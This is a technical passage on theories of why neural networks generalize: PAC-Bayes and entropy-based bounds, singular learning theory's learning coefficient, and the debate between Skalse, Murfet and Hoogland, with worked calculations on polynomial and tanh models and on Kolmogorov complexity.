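PAC-Bayes theory does give bounds that hold at finite n. One chooses a prior P over the weights in advance and, after training, any distribution Q. The error rates below are averages over networks drawn from Q. In the form that Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used, the theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

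kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ [ D(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ] / (n − 1).

Here kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are those error rates. If the training error is zero, the left side is −ln(1 − true error). For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a divergence D(Q‖P) of 5,000 nats then gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the true error.

By the earlier counting argument, for random labels with two classes, the prior probability of a perfect fit is at most 1,000 × 2^−n for all but at most one labeling in a thousand. If every network drawn from Q fits such a labeling perfectly, D(Q‖P) must be at least n ln 2 − 6.9, or 34,650 nats for 50,000 images. The theorem's error bound is then just over the 50% expected from blind guessing. The bound can be much lower for true labels, but only if the networks that fit them take up a much larger share of the prior.

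When Q is the prior restricted to networks that fit perfectly, D(Q‖P) equals minus the logarithm of the prior probability of a perfect fit. Ard Louis's group at Oxford approximated this probability for neural networks and found that the resulting bound rises with the share of randomized labels.

Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with SGD, then used gradient descent again to find a normal distribution Q around it that minimized the bound. They believed their bounds were the first informative ones for trained networks with more parameters than examples. The bounds apply to a randomized network that draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction, not to the original SGD network. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for MultiLayer Perceptrons* (2020) later reported a higher bound for random labels than for real ones, using a perceptron trained on 10,000 MNIST images.

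Some bounds that depend on the trained network behave less well. Nagarajan and Kolter showed in 2019 that several bounds based on the size of the trained weights rise as the training set grows, even though the test error falls. They also constructed a problem in which gradient descent generalizes well but any bound that must hold for all classifiers in the class at once is uninformative.

Maurer and colleagues report the most recent results of this kind. Their bound uses the area under the training-error curve at higher temperatures, and they extended their tests to the full ten-class version of MNIST.

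| Task and network | Error from held-out data | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class MNIST, several networks (Dziugaite and Roy) | about 3% | 16–22% |
| Ten-class MNIST, fully connected (Maurer and colleagues) | 3.4% | 24.7% |
| Ten-class MNIST, convolutional (Maurer and colleagues) | 1.8% | 20.3% |

The tasks differ, so the table doesn't measure progress since 2017. Maurer and colleagues compare their figures with those of an earlier method that trains networks specifically to obtain a low bound. That method's best bounds for the same two architectures were 31.6% and 21.7%, and those networks had higher test errors (9.2% and 5.1%).

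The comparison makes the newer method look better than it should, because its practical bounds are not strictly guaranteed. A rigorous version would need step sizes of around one ten-millionth even under generous assumptions, and would run far too slowly. Maurer and colleagues instead use a rescaling, which multiplied the areas in the two-class experiments by 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10. The rescaling makes the random-label result correct by construction, so only the results on true labels test the method. They justify it on the grounds that sampling errors should affect both sets of labels in the same proportion, but they sketch an argument for this only for linear regression.

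### A bound based on entropy

Atsushi Suzuki (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, removes the model from the bound altogether. His bound depends on the Rényi entropy of the distribution Q that generates complete examples, each an image with its label:

H_α = ln( Σ Q(z)^α ) / (1 − α).

The parameter α controls how much weight rare examples receive. When M examples are equally likely, H_α is ln M for every α, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the ordinary entropy. Let κ be the smallest value of n^α exp((1 − α)H_α) for α between 0 and 1. For M equally likely examples, κ is M or n, whichever is smaller. With a loss between 0 and 1, the generalization gap is at most

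√( [ (κ + √(½ n ln(2/δ₃))) (3 ln n + ln 2π + ln(1/δ₂)) + ln(1/δ₁) ] / 2n ),

with probability at least 1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃).

The theorem requires an algorithm whose output depends only on how often each example occurs in the training set. If there are few distinct examples, there are relatively few possible combinations of these counts, so the algorithm has few possible outputs, however large the model is. The theorem covers only deterministic algorithms, so it does not apply to SGD.

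Suppose there are only 100 possible images, all equally likely, and 50,000 training examples. The table uses δ = 0.01 for each of the three terms.

| Labels | κ | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each image has one natural label | 100 | 42% |
| Each image has one random label that never changes | 100 | 42% |
| A fresh random label among ten at every appearance | 1,000 | 73% |

Drawing a new random label each time an image appears raises the entropy by ln 10, and the bound rises with it. Suzuki uses this to explain the random-label experiments. If each image instead keeps one fixed random label, the entropy is the same as with the natural labels, so the bound is the same for a simple rule and an arbitrary one. That is harmless here, because each image appears about 500 times and a network that memorized the labels would predict well.

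The bound on the gap is uninformative for real photographs, because they almost never repeat. Once the ordinary entropy exceeds ln n, which is 10.8 nats for 50,000 examples, κ equals n for any α. The bound is then 4.4, or 440%, for both true and random labels, so it can't distinguish the two cases in the setting of the 2016 experiments.

Suzuki also uses a no-free-lunch theorem to give a lower bound on the number of examples needed for learning, which is on the order of the exponential of the entropy of the examples. Such theorems apply to learners that must handle arbitrary labelings. Networks learn from far fewer photographs than this bound requires, so natural labels must have some property that the entropy doesn't capture.

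### What λ adds to these quantities, and what it lacks

The learning coefficient describes how the evidence changes with the sample size. In a regular model, every curvature h_i in Smith and Le's formula grows in proportion to n, so each parameter adds ½ log n to the negative log evidence. In a singular model, this can be wrong. For K = w⁴, the curvature at the minimum is zero, so a quadratic approximation gives no penalty for fitting w. Because λ = 1/4, the correct penalty is ¼ log n, or 2.7 nats at n = 50,000.

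PAC-Bayes bounds have a similar link to the learning coefficient λ. If Q is the ordinary posterior and the model contains the truth, D(Q‖P) is about λ log n for large n. With λ = 487.5 and n = 10,000, the right side of the theorem is about 0.45, while the λ/n law predicts an excess loss of 0.049 nats. The bound is larger by a factor of about log n, though the comparison is rough because the two numbers measure different kinds of error.

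The law also gives a value for the error, whereas the other theorems give only an upper limit. An architecture with a lower PAC-Bayes bound than another may still have a higher error. But if two models both contain the true distribution, the one with the lower λ will have the lower Bayesian error once n is large enough.

This leaves open how large n must be, which depends on the smallest terms in the loss. If the w² term in the earlier example K = w⁴ + 0.001w² had a coefficient of one millionth instead, it would dominate only beyond about half a trillion examples. Until then, the law would overstate the learner's error by a factor of about two. In his post, Hoogland dismissed the worry about n, arguing that a few trillion tokens, the word fragments language models train on, is much closer to infinity than to zero, but that comparison ignores how small the terms in the loss can be.

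Hoogland took other limitations more seriously. The true distribution never lies exactly in the model, and the error in the theorems differs from the one practitioners usually mean. His biggest doubt was whether we can learn much about SGD from Bayesian inference. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the first problem because they don't require the model to contain the true distribution. Q can also be the distribution of networks that a randomized training procedure produces, Bayesian or not, although someone still has to calculate how far that distribution is from the prior.

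## Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

Hoogland's introductory post connects singular learning theory to generalization through three equivalences: more complex singularities mean fewer effective parameters, fewer effective parameters mean simpler functions, and simpler functions generalize better. Watanabe's theorems relate λ directly to the error, without reference to simplicity. In November 2023, Joar Skalse, who had earlier worked on why neural networks generalize, disputed the second equivalence in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the post that Forré replied to.

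### Skalse's polynomial

Skalse's counterexample is a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that fits

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Five numbers are enough to specify a polynomial of degree four, so this model is overparameterized. It is also singular and analytic, so Watanabe's theorems apply.

Suppose the learner has seen only the point (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse considers the constant 1 the best guess because it is the simplest, but he claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ. To get x⁴, the four products have to be zero, and once one factor of a product is zero, the other factors can take any value. To get 1, the longest product has to equal 1, which leaves fewer ways to change the parameters without changing the function. He concludes that this learner favours complex functions and should generalize worse than one without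 the redundant parameters. He expects the same from a polynomial model with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points.

His general argument has four steps:

1. To understand how a learner generalizes, we have to know its inductive bias, which is its preference among the functions that fit the data.
2. In a Bayesian learner, this bias comes from the prior over the parameters and from the map that turns parameters into functions.
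3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both.
4. So it cannot explain generalization.

Step 3 is wrong as worded because, as Forré pointed out, λ is calculated from that map. But the theorems hold for every map that meets their assumptions. If some of these maps give complex functions a lower λ than simple ones, the assumptions alone don't explain why a learner would favour simple functions. We therefore need to check whether this happens with the polynomial. Nobody in the discussion calculated its learning coefficients, so the check below is not taken from there.

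### Checking the example

With normal noise of variance 1 and x = 1 as the only input, K is half the square of

θ₁ + θ₂θ₃ + θ₄θ₅θ₆ + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ − 1.

Since θ₁ appears on its own, we can replace it as a coordinate with this whole expression. K is then proportional to the square of a single coordinate, so the solutions form a smooth surface with λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere. On this data, λ is therefore the same for x⁴ and 1.

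If the inputs are spread over an interval, K behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own parameters, so the coefficients' contributions to λ add up, and so do their contributions to m − 1. A nonzero coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ and nothing to m − 1. A zero coefficient that is a product of k parameters also contributes 1/2 to λ, but k − 1 to m − 1, as in the earlier example K = (ab)². Skalse's count of free directions does not account for this, because when all the factors of a product are zero, we can change any one of them freely, but not all of them together.

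So λ is 5/2 whichever polynomial is the true function, and only the multiplicity varies. Skalse's ordering is right, but it appears only in the log log n term.

A small change to the model moves the ordering into λ itself. Replace the products with powers:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂²x³ + θ₃³x² + θ₄⁴x + θ₅⁵.

A coefficient written as θ^k contributes 1/(2k) to λ when it is zero, because K grows like θ^(2k) near θ = 0. It still contributes 1/2 when it is nonzero.

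| True function | Products: λ | Products: m | Powers: λ (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 1.14 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 | 1.39 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 1.48 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 1.54 |
| x⁴ + x³ + x² + x + 1 | 5/2 | 1 | 2.50 |

With powers, the λ/n law predicts an excess loss about 35% higher when the true function is the constant 1 than when it is x⁴. So the objection still holds, because a model can meet all the theory's assumptions and have a lower λ for x⁴ than for 1.

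To see what this means at finite precision, we give each parameter a uniform prior between −2 and 2, and call a polynomial close to x⁴ or to 1 if each of its five coefficients is within some tolerance of the right value. The table shows how many times more prior probability lies close to x⁴ than close to 1.

| Tolerance on each coefficient | Products | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 122 | 1,256 |
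| 0.00001 | 463 | 50,000 |

Both functions fit the point (1, 1), so seeing it leaves these odds roughly unchanged. Skalse's original learner therefore favours x⁴ over 1 by a wide margin, even though both have the same λ. With products, the odds grow slowly as the tolerance shrinks, because only m differs. With powers, they grow by a factor of 40 in each row.

Skalse's other prediction, that the redundant parameters make generalization worse, does not hold in the limit of many examples. A plain polynomial model with five free coefficients has λ = 5/2 and m = 1 whatever the true function is. The model with products has the same λ and a higher m for all five single-term functions, so its predicted error is slightly lower than the plain model's. The model with powers has a lower λ as well. Both models give extra prior probability to coefficients near zero, which helps whenever most of the true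 coefficients are zero. Skalse was concerned with small samples, where these limiting results may not apply.

The last row of the first table shows that λ still tracks some kind of simplicity in the model with powers, because dropping terms from a polynomial never raises λ. However, λ ranks the single terms wrongly, and that ranking depends on which coefficient gets which power. Murfet's first reply refers to an earlier version of Skalse's example that attached the products in the opposite order, with θ₁ as the constant term and the product of five parameters multiplying x⁴. In that version, the multiplicities favour 1 over x⁴.

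### What Murfet and Hoogland replied

Murfet agreed that one could build a learner in which parameters near the zero function are hard to refine and parameters near x² are easy to refine. He didn't think this counted against the theory, because λ measures how hard it is to represent a distribution with the parameters of a given model and was not meant to measure how complex the distribution itself is.

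He also objected to the common reading of λ as the size of a basin. The size affects the free energy only through a constant that does not grow with n. λ measures how many bits it takes to refine a parameter that is already nearly right. Each halving of the divergence takes λ bits, so going from a divergence of ε to a smaller one of η takes about λ log₂(ε/η) bits. With λ = 950, as in the linear network whose true map has rank 10, going from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about 6,300 bits.

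This reading of the theorem is correct, but the constant can matter a lot when data are scarce. In the model with powers, the odds for x⁴ are 5 × δ^(−0.8) for a small tolerance δ. The exponent comes from the difference in λ and the 5 from the constant. In the model with products, λ has no effect on the odds, and they are still 17 to 1 at the coarsest tolerance. A learner with few examples chooses between functions at coarse tolerances, which is the case Skalse cares about.

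Urdshals and colleagues, including Murfet, later built this relativity into their two-part code. The code gives shorter descriptions to distributions that take up more of the parameter space, which they call simpler "according to the model's own implicit bias". For the model with powers at n = 10,000, the λ log n term makes the description of x⁴ about 5 bits shorter than that of 1. Their theorem therefore connects λ to compression without showing that functions with low λ are simple by any standard outside the model.

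Hoogland thought the example was unrepresentative because its symmetries are the same at all parameters. We can always double one factor of a product and halve another without changing the product. Neural networks also have symmetries that hold only at some parameters, and he considers these the important ones. For example, a network with one input and a layer of hinge units computes a line with bends. If two neighbouring segments line up, the bend between them disappears from the function, and we can move the bend of the unit that produced it anywhere along the straight stretch without effect. Simpler functions have more such freedom, and Hoogland expects the same to hold for loops, conditional statements and other building blocks of algorithms.

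But the polynomial also has symmetries of this second kind. The parameters that produce a given nonzero coefficient form a smooth surface, which breaks into pieces that cross when the coefficient is zero, as in the one-unit linear network with slope 0. These crossings produce the multiplicities of 7 to 11. The five single-term functions each have four zero coefficients and differ only in how many parameters those coefficients involve.

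He also suggested comparing relative values of λ, such as the distance below the maximum for the model class, because the absolute value depends on symmetries that the designer chose. In the model with powers the maximum is 2.5, and ranking the functions by their distance below it gives the same order as ranking them by λ. Relative values could help compare different architectures, but they don't answer the objection within one architecture.

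### λ and Kolmogorov complexity

Skalse said that describing a function as having a low λ is a type error, since the same function can have a high λ in one architecture and a low one in another. Hoogland replied that Kolmogorov complexity has the same defect. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so it depends on the programming language. But switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every object, because we can always write a translator between the languages. No comparable theorem is known for λ. Hoogland conjectured that the coefficients of two model classes stay within a bounded distortion of each other. Skalse pointed out that this seemed trivially true as stated, because λ has a minimum and a maximum in every class.

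The function x⁴ has low Kolmogorov complexity. So does x^500,000, since its exponent takes only about 19 bits to write down. Skalse said in the discussion that he had in mind a more intuitive notion of complexity, on which x² is a less plausible guess than 0. His example shows that a learner can favour implausible functions, but not that it can favour functions with long descriptions.

We can show by counting why the second is harder to arrange. At most 2^k distinguishable functions can each take up a share of at least 2^(−k) of the prior. We can list them in a fixed order and identify any one by its position, which takes k bits once we have described the architecture, the prior and the tolerance. So a function with a large share of the prior must have a short description, unless the architecture itself needs a long one.

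An architecture with a long description can favour a complex function. Suppose a model predicts one of two labels for each of 1,000 inputs. It has a built-in random table of numbers s_i, each +2 or −2, and the log-odds for input i are s_i + b_i³, where b_i is a parameter. If the true log-odds match the random table, every b_i is zero and λ = 1,000/6 ≈ 167. If the true log-odds are +2 for every input, about half of the b_i have to be nonzero and λ ≈ 333. The constant function is much simpler, but its λ is twice as high. This example works only because the random table is built into the model.

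A function with a short description may still take up very little of the prior, so the counting argument does not work in reverse. In the earlier model with log-odds a·b_i, for example, λ is 500 for a table in which every input has the same favourite label, just as it is for a random table. The same can happen in a neural network with one layer of hinge units, where every bend of the function needs its own unit, with a position and a change of slope to adjust. If the network has just enough units, a regular zigzag with 100 bends has the same λ as an irregular line with 100 bends, although a one-line program can draw the zigzag.

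Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, puts this asymmetry into more formal terms. His starting point is Solomonoff induction, an idealized and uncomputable form of Bayesian learning in which the hypotheses are all possible programs. Its total loss exceeds that of the best program by at most the length of that program in bits. For a Bayesian learner with a parameterized model, he proves a similar bound. For any parameter w* and any tolerance ε, the learner's expected total loss on N labels satisfies

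total loss ≤ total loss of w* + C(w*, ε) + Nε.

Here C(w*, ε) is −log₂ of the share of the prior whose log-probabilities are within ε of those of w* for every label on every possible input. If this share is 2^(−6,000) at ε = 0.01, the learner loses at most 6,500 bits more than w* over 50,000 labels, or 0.13 bits per label.

C plays the role of program length. It resembles the −log V(ε) that defines λ, but it requires agreement on all inputs instead of on average. In return, the bound holds for any number of examples and doesn't require them to be independent draws from one distribution.

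Bushnaq asks whether the two kinds of learner are equivalent up to a constant. He expects that a learner over programs can match a neural network, with an added term for describing the architecture, because a program can simulate the network. He thinks the converse is false in general. For polynomials, for example, a uniform prior probably behaves nothing like a uniform prior over programs. The converse may hold for architectures that can run programs, such as recurrent networks or transformers that write out intermediate steps. He had expected this ability to be enough, but the proof for transformers was harder than he thought, and he left the question open.

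### Longer programs with a lower λ

λ can also disagree with description length when the model does consist of programs. Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, studied a universal machine that reads its program from a tape and may misread each bit with a small probability. These probabilities are the parameters, so the set of programs becomes part of a continuous space in which λ is defined. A bit that the program never uses adds nothing to λ, and a bit that it does use adds at most 1/2. So far, λ follows the length of the program.

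But suppose the output stays correct as long as the machine misreads a given bit at most s times during a run. Murfet proves that this bit adds at most 1/(s + 2) to the learning coefficient. His argument allows a slightly stronger bound of 1/(2s + 2), because the probability of a wrong output is of order p^(s+1), where p is the probability of misreading the bit, and K behaves like the square of that.

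A program of 100 bits, each read once by the machine, has a λ of 50 if any misreading spoils the output. Suppose 30 more bits of code run the program three times and take a majority vote. Each original bit can then be misread once without spoiling the output, so together the original bits contribute 25 to λ. If the 30 new bits have no such protection, they contribute 15, for a total of 40. The second program is longer and slower but has a lower λ, so with enough data the Bayesian posterior will favour it.

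On this evidence, λ measures robustness to small changes in the parameters, and short programs are only one way to be robust. Murfet notes that nobody knows whether training tends to produce error correction in neural networks. He suggests that backup heads in transformers, components that take over when others fail, might be an example of such error correction.

### Is the link better in neural networks?

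Liam Carroll, who had written an introductory series on the theory, called the polynomial example "quite pathological". He expects λ to correlate reasonably well with Kolmogorov complexity in practice, and mentioned a small experiment in which the posterior favored a network with one active unit over one with two. Skalse agreed on both points. He thinks a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but that this is an extra assumption that does not follow from the theorems.

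The exact results for shallow networks support them. In the two-layer linear network, λ rises with the rank of the true map as long as the network isn't too wide. The effect is larger in the earlier tanh network with 128 hidden units, where λ is at most about 5.7 if the true function is zero. If the function needs 10 distinct units, λ is at most about 15.4, with 10 from those units and 5.4 from the rest. If it needs all 128, every parameter matters and λ is 128. λ is lower when the true function needs fewer units than the network has because, as a commenter on Skalse's post explained, the spare units can change in many ways without affecting the output.

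Simplicity here means that a small network of the same kind can compute the function, which is a narrower notion than having a short description. The regular zigzag has a short description, but no small network of this kind can compute it. The two notions may be closer for deeper networks, which can reuse the same units for many bends, but there are no exact values of λ to check this against.

Skalse argues that singular learning theory is no longer needed to explain generalization once we assume that neural networks favour simple functions and that low λ goes with simplicity. This is too strong, because for a Bayesian learner λ determines how quickly the error falls as examples accumulate, which we can't work out from a bias towards simple functions. But he is right that the bias has to come from the architecture and the prior, since a theorem that covers both his polynomials and neural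 networks cannot explain why only the networks have this bias.

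## Does the theory leave the role of natural data unexplained?

Singular learning theory can say that an image classifier generalizes because λ is low for photographs with their true labels, provided that the learner is Bayesian, there are enough examples, and a low λ goes with a simple function in the architecture used. The objection is that this leaves the low λ unexplained. Watanabe's theorems hold for a huge variety of true distributions, so they contain nothing specific to photographs, and we find out that λ̂ is low only by measuring it in a network that already classifies photographs well.

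A commenter on Hoogland's 2023 survey of generalization theory made a similar point. In the commenter's view, singular learning theory shows that Bayesian learners with very singular solutions generalize well, but leaves open why neural networks have such solutions on "natural" data sets and how much of the result carries over to SGD.

### Murfet's two questions

In his discussion with Skalse, Murfet separated two questions that people often run together:

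- How can an overparameterized model generalize at all, when classical criteria such as the BIC penalize every parameter?
- Why do neural networks, out of all overparameterized models, generalize well on the data that people actually use?

Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering how such models can generalize at all. He lists some open questions, including whether the limit of many examples is appropriate, how the Bayesian error relates to ordinary test error, and whether real data satisfy relatively finite variance. But the theory had explained enough that he felt no personal urge to resolve them. Skalse found little mystery to begin with, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner gives some prior probability to every computable hypothesis and so always has far more hypotheses than the data can rule out.

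Murfet and Skalse also agree that the theory has not yet explained why networks generalize on natural data. Murfet wrote that any explanation must use some fact about neural networks in particular, and that the theory had few such facts: results for tanh networks, bounds for shallow networks of hinge units, and Aoyagi's work on deep linear networks. He added that we don't understand what separates neural networks from other singular models, "nor what we mean by 'natural'". Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also conceded that introductory posts had misled some readers, and that he had met people who believed the theory had already explained generalization on natural data.

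What Murfet defends is a reduction. Take a single network drawn at random from the posterior. Its expected loss on new examples is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best parameters and ν is the singular fluctuation, which reflects how much the predictions vary across the posterior. Watanabe calls the corresponding error the Gibbs generalization error. In the AXRP interview, Murfet describes it as closer to what practitioners mean by test error than the error of the posterior average is. In the earlier example of a normal distribution with an unknown mean, λ and ν are both 1/2. At n = 100, a random draw from the posterior therefore has an expected excess loss of 0.01 nats, twice that of the posterior average.

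The puzzle is then why L₀, λ and ν are all low for neural networks trained on natural data. L₀ matters more here than the usual wording of the objection suggests. When labels are drawn at random, independently of the images, λ is also low and only L₀ is large. Natural data are therefore unusual in that the same parameters have both a low loss and a low λ.

The reduction does more than rename the error, because λ comes from the shape of the loss and, in a few models, we can calculate it without training anything. In a linear network, for example, it depends on the rank of the true map. Murfet suggests another use for λ in the interview. Suppose training can move to either of two similar solutions, one simpler and the other more accurate. We can estimate both LLCs, predict which solution has the higher posterior probability, and then check whether SGD moves to it. In his group's experiments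 on a toy model of superposition, where a small network has to represent more features than it has hidden units, SGD did seem to follow the posterior. He says it is very unclear whether this holds in general.

Such a prediction compares two solutions to the same problem. It doesn't explain why photographs have a good solution for the network to find.

### The charge of sleight of hand

Skalse calls the theory's generalization result "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". He argues that it shows only that a learner generalizes well relative to its own prior, which is uninformative unless we also believe that this prior suits the problems we are likely to meet.

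This criticism is too harsh as a description of the theorem. The λ/n law holds for each fixed truth that meets its conditions, with error measured against that truth. The criticism would be fair for a theorem stating that the Bayesian learner has the lowest possible average loss when the true parameters are drawn from its own prior, because that is true by construction. The λ/n law also holds for a learner with an unsuitable prior, although an unsuitable prior or architecture can raise λ or increase the number of examples needed before the law becomes accurate.

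But both effects can be enormous, so Skalse's practical point stands. The theorems apply to his polynomial learner, yet it is biased toward x⁴ after one example.

Another participant accepted Skalse's description but still thought the result was valuable. They compared it to the law that light follows a locally fastest path, which is informative even though that path needn't be the simplest one. The comparison is fair, but predicting a ray's path also requires knowing what the ray passes through, and nobody can supply the equivalent information for photographs.

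### Every account needs an assumption about the world

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no theory of generalization can do without an assumption about the data. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner, averaged over all possible problems with two labels, is right on exactly half of the examples it has not seen. This is because, whatever a learner predicts for a new input, as many labelings agree with the prediction as disagree.

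Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, proved a version in terms of description length. Take n labels drawn uniformly from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has a loss on those labels of at least

ln C − (ln 2 / n) [ K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c ].

K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier in bits, and c is a small constant. For 50,000 labels, ten classes and δ = 0.01, a classifier that can be described in 10,000 bits has a training loss of at least 2.16 nats, ignoring c. Guessing uniformly gives 2.30. A classifier that fits the labels perfectly needs a description of about 166,000 bits, as long as the list of labels itself. The theorem still allows exceptional labelings that a short program can fit, as does the earlier counting bound, which limits only the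 average labeling.

Other theories of generalization also need assumptions, so this is not a defect specific to singular learning theory. A VC bound is useful only if a limited class contains a good classifier, and a PAC-Bayes bound is useful only if the prior gives enough weight to good classifiers.

Still, some assumptions are easier to check than others. The claim that these labels have a short description is about the data alone, and we can support it with any compression method. The claim that λ is low for this network on these data depends on both the network and the data, and with photographs we can investigate it only by training the network. The no-free-lunch theorems justify making an assumption about the world, but a theory should still state what it assumes.

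### Is the machinery still needed?

Skalse's own explanation is that simple functions take up far more of a neural network's parameter space than complex ones, and that training finds a given function roughly as often as random sampling of the parameters would. He argues that once we accept this, λ adds nothing to the explanation.

Whether he is right depends on what we count as a function. If only the predicted class of each image matters and there are finitely many images, there are finitely many functions, each with a definite share of the prior. Suppose the function that gives the true labels has a share of 2^(−10,000). A Bayesian learner over these functions has a total log loss of at most 10,000 bits, however many labels it predicts. Over 50,000 labels, that is at most 0.2 bits (0.14 nats) per label, and the calculation doesn't involve λ.

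In networks that output probabilities, by contrast, any exact function usually has a zero share of the prior, so we have to ask how much of the prior lies within some tolerance of it. In principle, we could measure that share at the tolerance that matters, without taking the limit that defines λ. So Skalse is right that an explanation can start from a bias towards simple functions. But in a continuous model we still have to measure that bias, and λ̂ is one of the few tools for doing so.

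Skalse's explanation also has a gap. A commenter on his post pointed out that any parameter-function map with a short description must give little volume to functions with long descriptions, by a version of the counting argument in the previous section. This is also true of maps that produce polynomials, yet they can generalize poorly. The commenter suggested that neural networks do better because they give substantial volume to more of the simple functions. Neither Skalse's argument nor singular learning theory explains why they would.

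Polynomials can do well with a suitable prior. Goldblum and colleagues fitted a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grew with the square of the term's degree. It did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when there were few data points, and as well as an ordinary high-degree one when there were many. The penalty worked because it suited the functions they were fitting. To explain why neural networks succeed, we have to identify how they are similarly suited to natural data, and there are several proposals.

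### Data that a smaller network could have produced

The commenter who explained why spare units lower λ was defending the theory with an example. In the example, a network with three hidden units generates the data, and we model the data with a network that has four.

The commenter gave no numbers, but we can work out a small case. The model is the sum of four terms a_i tanh(b_i x) plus normal noise, so it has eight parameters.

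- If the truth needs four distinct units, K rises in all eight directions and λ = 4.
- If it needs three, the spare unit can have an output weight of zero. K then rises in the six directions of the working units and in the spare output weight, which gives 3.5.
- The spare unit can also copy a working unit and share its output. K rises as a square when the two output weights have the wrong sum, and again when the weighted average of the two input weights is wrong. Moving the input weights apart while holding that average fixed changes the function only in proportion to the square of the separation, so K rises as its fourth power. These contribute 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, and the other two units contribute 2, for a total of λ = 3.25.

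A model with exactly three units would have λ = 3, so the unnecessary fourth unit adds only 1/4 to λ, while a necessary one would add 1. At n = 1,000, the λ log n term is 22.4 nats for the narrow truth and 27.6 for the wide one.

Skalse asked whether this simply assumes that a network's inductive bias matches our own beliefs about the world. The commenter said no, because it assumes only that smaller networks describe the world better. Skalse answered that the two assumptions become equivalent if we also assume that networks favour functions a small network can compute, which he thought would not be hard to justify.

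The calculation justifies that addition, at least in this model, but the claim about the world needs separate evidence. Some evidence comes from pruning, since researchers can often delete many of a trained network's weights with little effect on its predictions. They can delete fewer from a network that has memorized random labels. At the lower of the two storage rates given earlier, 0.78 bits per parameter, 50,000 random labels with ten classes need at least 213,000 parameters, though that rate comes from small transformers and may not apply to image classifiers.

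The argument also applies to pure noise. If the output is unrelated to the input, a network with no hidden units can represent the truth, and λ is at most 1 in the four-unit model. A truth that a narrow network can represent explains fast learning only when that network also predicts well.

### Labels with short descriptions

Goldblum and colleagues propose that natural data have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks are biased toward such data. To test the first claim, they used trained networks to compress labels. If the sender and receiver both have the images, the sender can transmit the classifier and then the labels, which take about as many bits as the classifier's total cross-entropy loss.

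For 50,000 labels in ten classes, the direct encoding takes 166,000 bits. A classifier with a loss of 0.5 nats reduces this to 36,000, so the total is shorter only if the classifier can be described in fewer than 130,000 bits. An ordinary network with a million 32-bit weights is far too large, so Goldblum and colleagues first compressed the networks. They then encoded the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular data sets they tried in far fewer bits than the direct encoding takes. The chance of shortening uniformly random data by k bits is at most 2^(1−k), so luck can't plausibly explain a saving of even 100 bits.

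They then tested how specialized the networks' inductive biases are. They turned tables of data, including airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images by making each column a pixel, and trained small convolutional networks on them. The networks generalized well even though these images have none of the spatial structure that convolutional networks exploit. Error bounds based on the size of the compressed networks accounted for most of this performance.

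Language models gave more direct evidence of a preference for simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues built number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 models assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and the preference was stronger in the largest model than in much smaller ones. However, GPT-3 had been trained on human text, so the preference partly reflects its training data.

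The experiment with untrained networks avoids that problem. Each network was a GPT-2 with fresh random weights, and it generated a sequence of ten binary symbols. The measure of complexity was the length of the sequence's shortest repeating pattern. Simple sequences were exponentially more common than complex ones. So this architecture is biased toward repetition before training, although repetition is a very limited form of simplicity.

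None of these experiments measured λ. A short description does not guarantee a low λ, or that a network can compute the function. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer does a bounded amount of computation per input, which prevents it from implementing many simple algorithms.

To account for computation, Bushnaq considers a Bayesian learner that runs only programs within fixed limits on length, time and memory. Its expected total loss is at most that of any program p in the set, plus the length of p's shortest description in bits. The learner can still do well when the true process needs far more computation than the limits allow, as long as some program within them approximates it well. Bushnaq says he doesn't know why so many real problems have such a program, but suggests it may be related to the fact that abstractions can describe much of the world well while leaving out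 most of the detail.

He also asks whether C(w*, ε), the description length in his bound for neural networks, grows in proportion to log(1/ε) for small ε. If so, the constant of proportionality would be a quantity related to λ that also covers inputs from outside the training distribution, such as indoor photographs of animals for a network trained on outdoor ones. He suggests that researchers might estimate it with the sampling method used for λ̂, but he reports no measurements.

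SGD may fail to learn even a short, fast program. Suppose each input has 100 random bits, and the label is determined by whether the number of ones among 50 hidden positions is odd or even. A Bayesian learner that gives every subset of positions the same prior probability will almost certainly identify the right one after 110 examples. But a rule that leaves out just one of the hidden positions is right only half the time, so gradient descent gets almost no sign that it is close. For SGD to succeed on natural data, the data must therefore have some further property, such as partial solutions that already improve predictions.

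### Problems made of simple steps

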